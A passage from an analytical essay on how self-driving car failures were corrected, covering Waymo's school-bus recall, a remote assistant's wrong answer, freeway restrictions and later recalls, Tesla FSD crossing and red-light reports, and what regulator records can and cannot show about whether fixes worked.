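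The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On November 24, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend service because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

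A pause would have given the engineers time to test the fix without exposing children to its failures. Waymo's position had some basis, because there had been no collisions and its Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison can help judge how dangerous the cars were, but not whether the fix worked.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

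The best-documented later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
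3. Another car passed the bus.
4. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

The car had stopped correctly and asked for help at a sensible moment, as a robot-gated system should, but the human's answer led it to commit a violation. Robot-gated training methods usually treat the expert's response as correct. If developers had used this answer as a training label without checking it, the policy would have learned that it can ignore a bus with its stop arms out.

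The incident also doesn't prove that the November fix failed. The fix was meant to stop cars from driving on to get out of a bus's way, whereas in January the car was waiting for someone to confirm that the signals were active. Either fault could produce the same violation, so fixing one would not prevent every violation. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not yet include a probable cause.

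WIRED reported that Waymo and the school district also held a half-day data-collection session. More recordings of school buses could help a car detect whether a bus's signals are on. They would help less with the fault behind the recall, because the cars involved had already slowed or stopped for the bus.

The NTSB later added a March 25 case to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). In November, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

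Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the period after the fix is also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next eight school months, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to about three. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential and that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

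Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If its cars in Austin had kept committing one violation a week, there would have been about 20 in the school weeks between late March and early November, so luck can't explain the lack of citations. The cars may have improved, or they may have committed violations that didn't lead to citations. Any improvement might not have come from the November fix, since Waymo had had months to make other changes by March.

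### Restricting the cars first

After a problem with freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes, according to its filing for a June 2026 recall (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway driving on June 25.

A restriction of this kind works immediately and doesn't depend on what a policy learns, but the company loses business, and the restriction can last only until the cars return. Five months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It issued another recall that day because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signaled them to.

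Entering a closed lane resembles the June problem, which suggests that the first fix was too narrow. But the two could have separate causes, as the school-bus violations did, and a closed lane is not always a construction zone.

### Railroad crossings and a single intersection

A driver can take over from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so its failures at railroad crossings should produce the same kind of log as Huang's corrections. In September 2025 NBC News reported on several drivers whose cars had failed to stop for trains or crossing signals. Some of these failures were caught on video. Similar complaints online dated back to 2023, so they covered several versions of the software.

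These are individual accounts from people who chose to report them. They make it likely that the problem persisted after some updates, but they can't show how often it happened or whether it became rarer.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a broader investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into traffic violations with the system on, mainly running red lights and driving into the wrong lane. NHTSA said it would also consider railroad crossings, but this is not a finding that the system is defective there.

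That investigation included several Teslas that had run a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, a case close to the red-light example used throughout the theory of corrections. NHTSA noted that Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there. Tesla evidently received the repeated reports and made a change in response, but the change may have helped only at that intersection.

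### Fixes that leave little trace

Waymo's earlier correction for gates and chains had a better outcome. The company counted 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. It updated the whole fleet by the end of 2024 and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 to document the change. NHTSA closed its investigation two months later, whereas it opened a new one after the school-bus recall.

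The closure is evidence that the fix worked, but weaker evidence than a count of collisions per mile before and after the update. The example is also of little use for judging takeovers, because the error signal was a collision. The car's sensors can register an impact with a gate even if nobody is watching, and the company and the regulator can agree that it should not have happened.

Public records overrepresent failures that lasted long enough for someone to complain, film the car or get hurt. If Waymo's engineers had traced the fault on September 22, when their monitoring flagged the first school-bus case, they might have fixed it before any police officer wrote a ticket. Nobody outside the companies can count the failures that were fixed before the public noticed, so the cases here cannot show how often corrections succeed.
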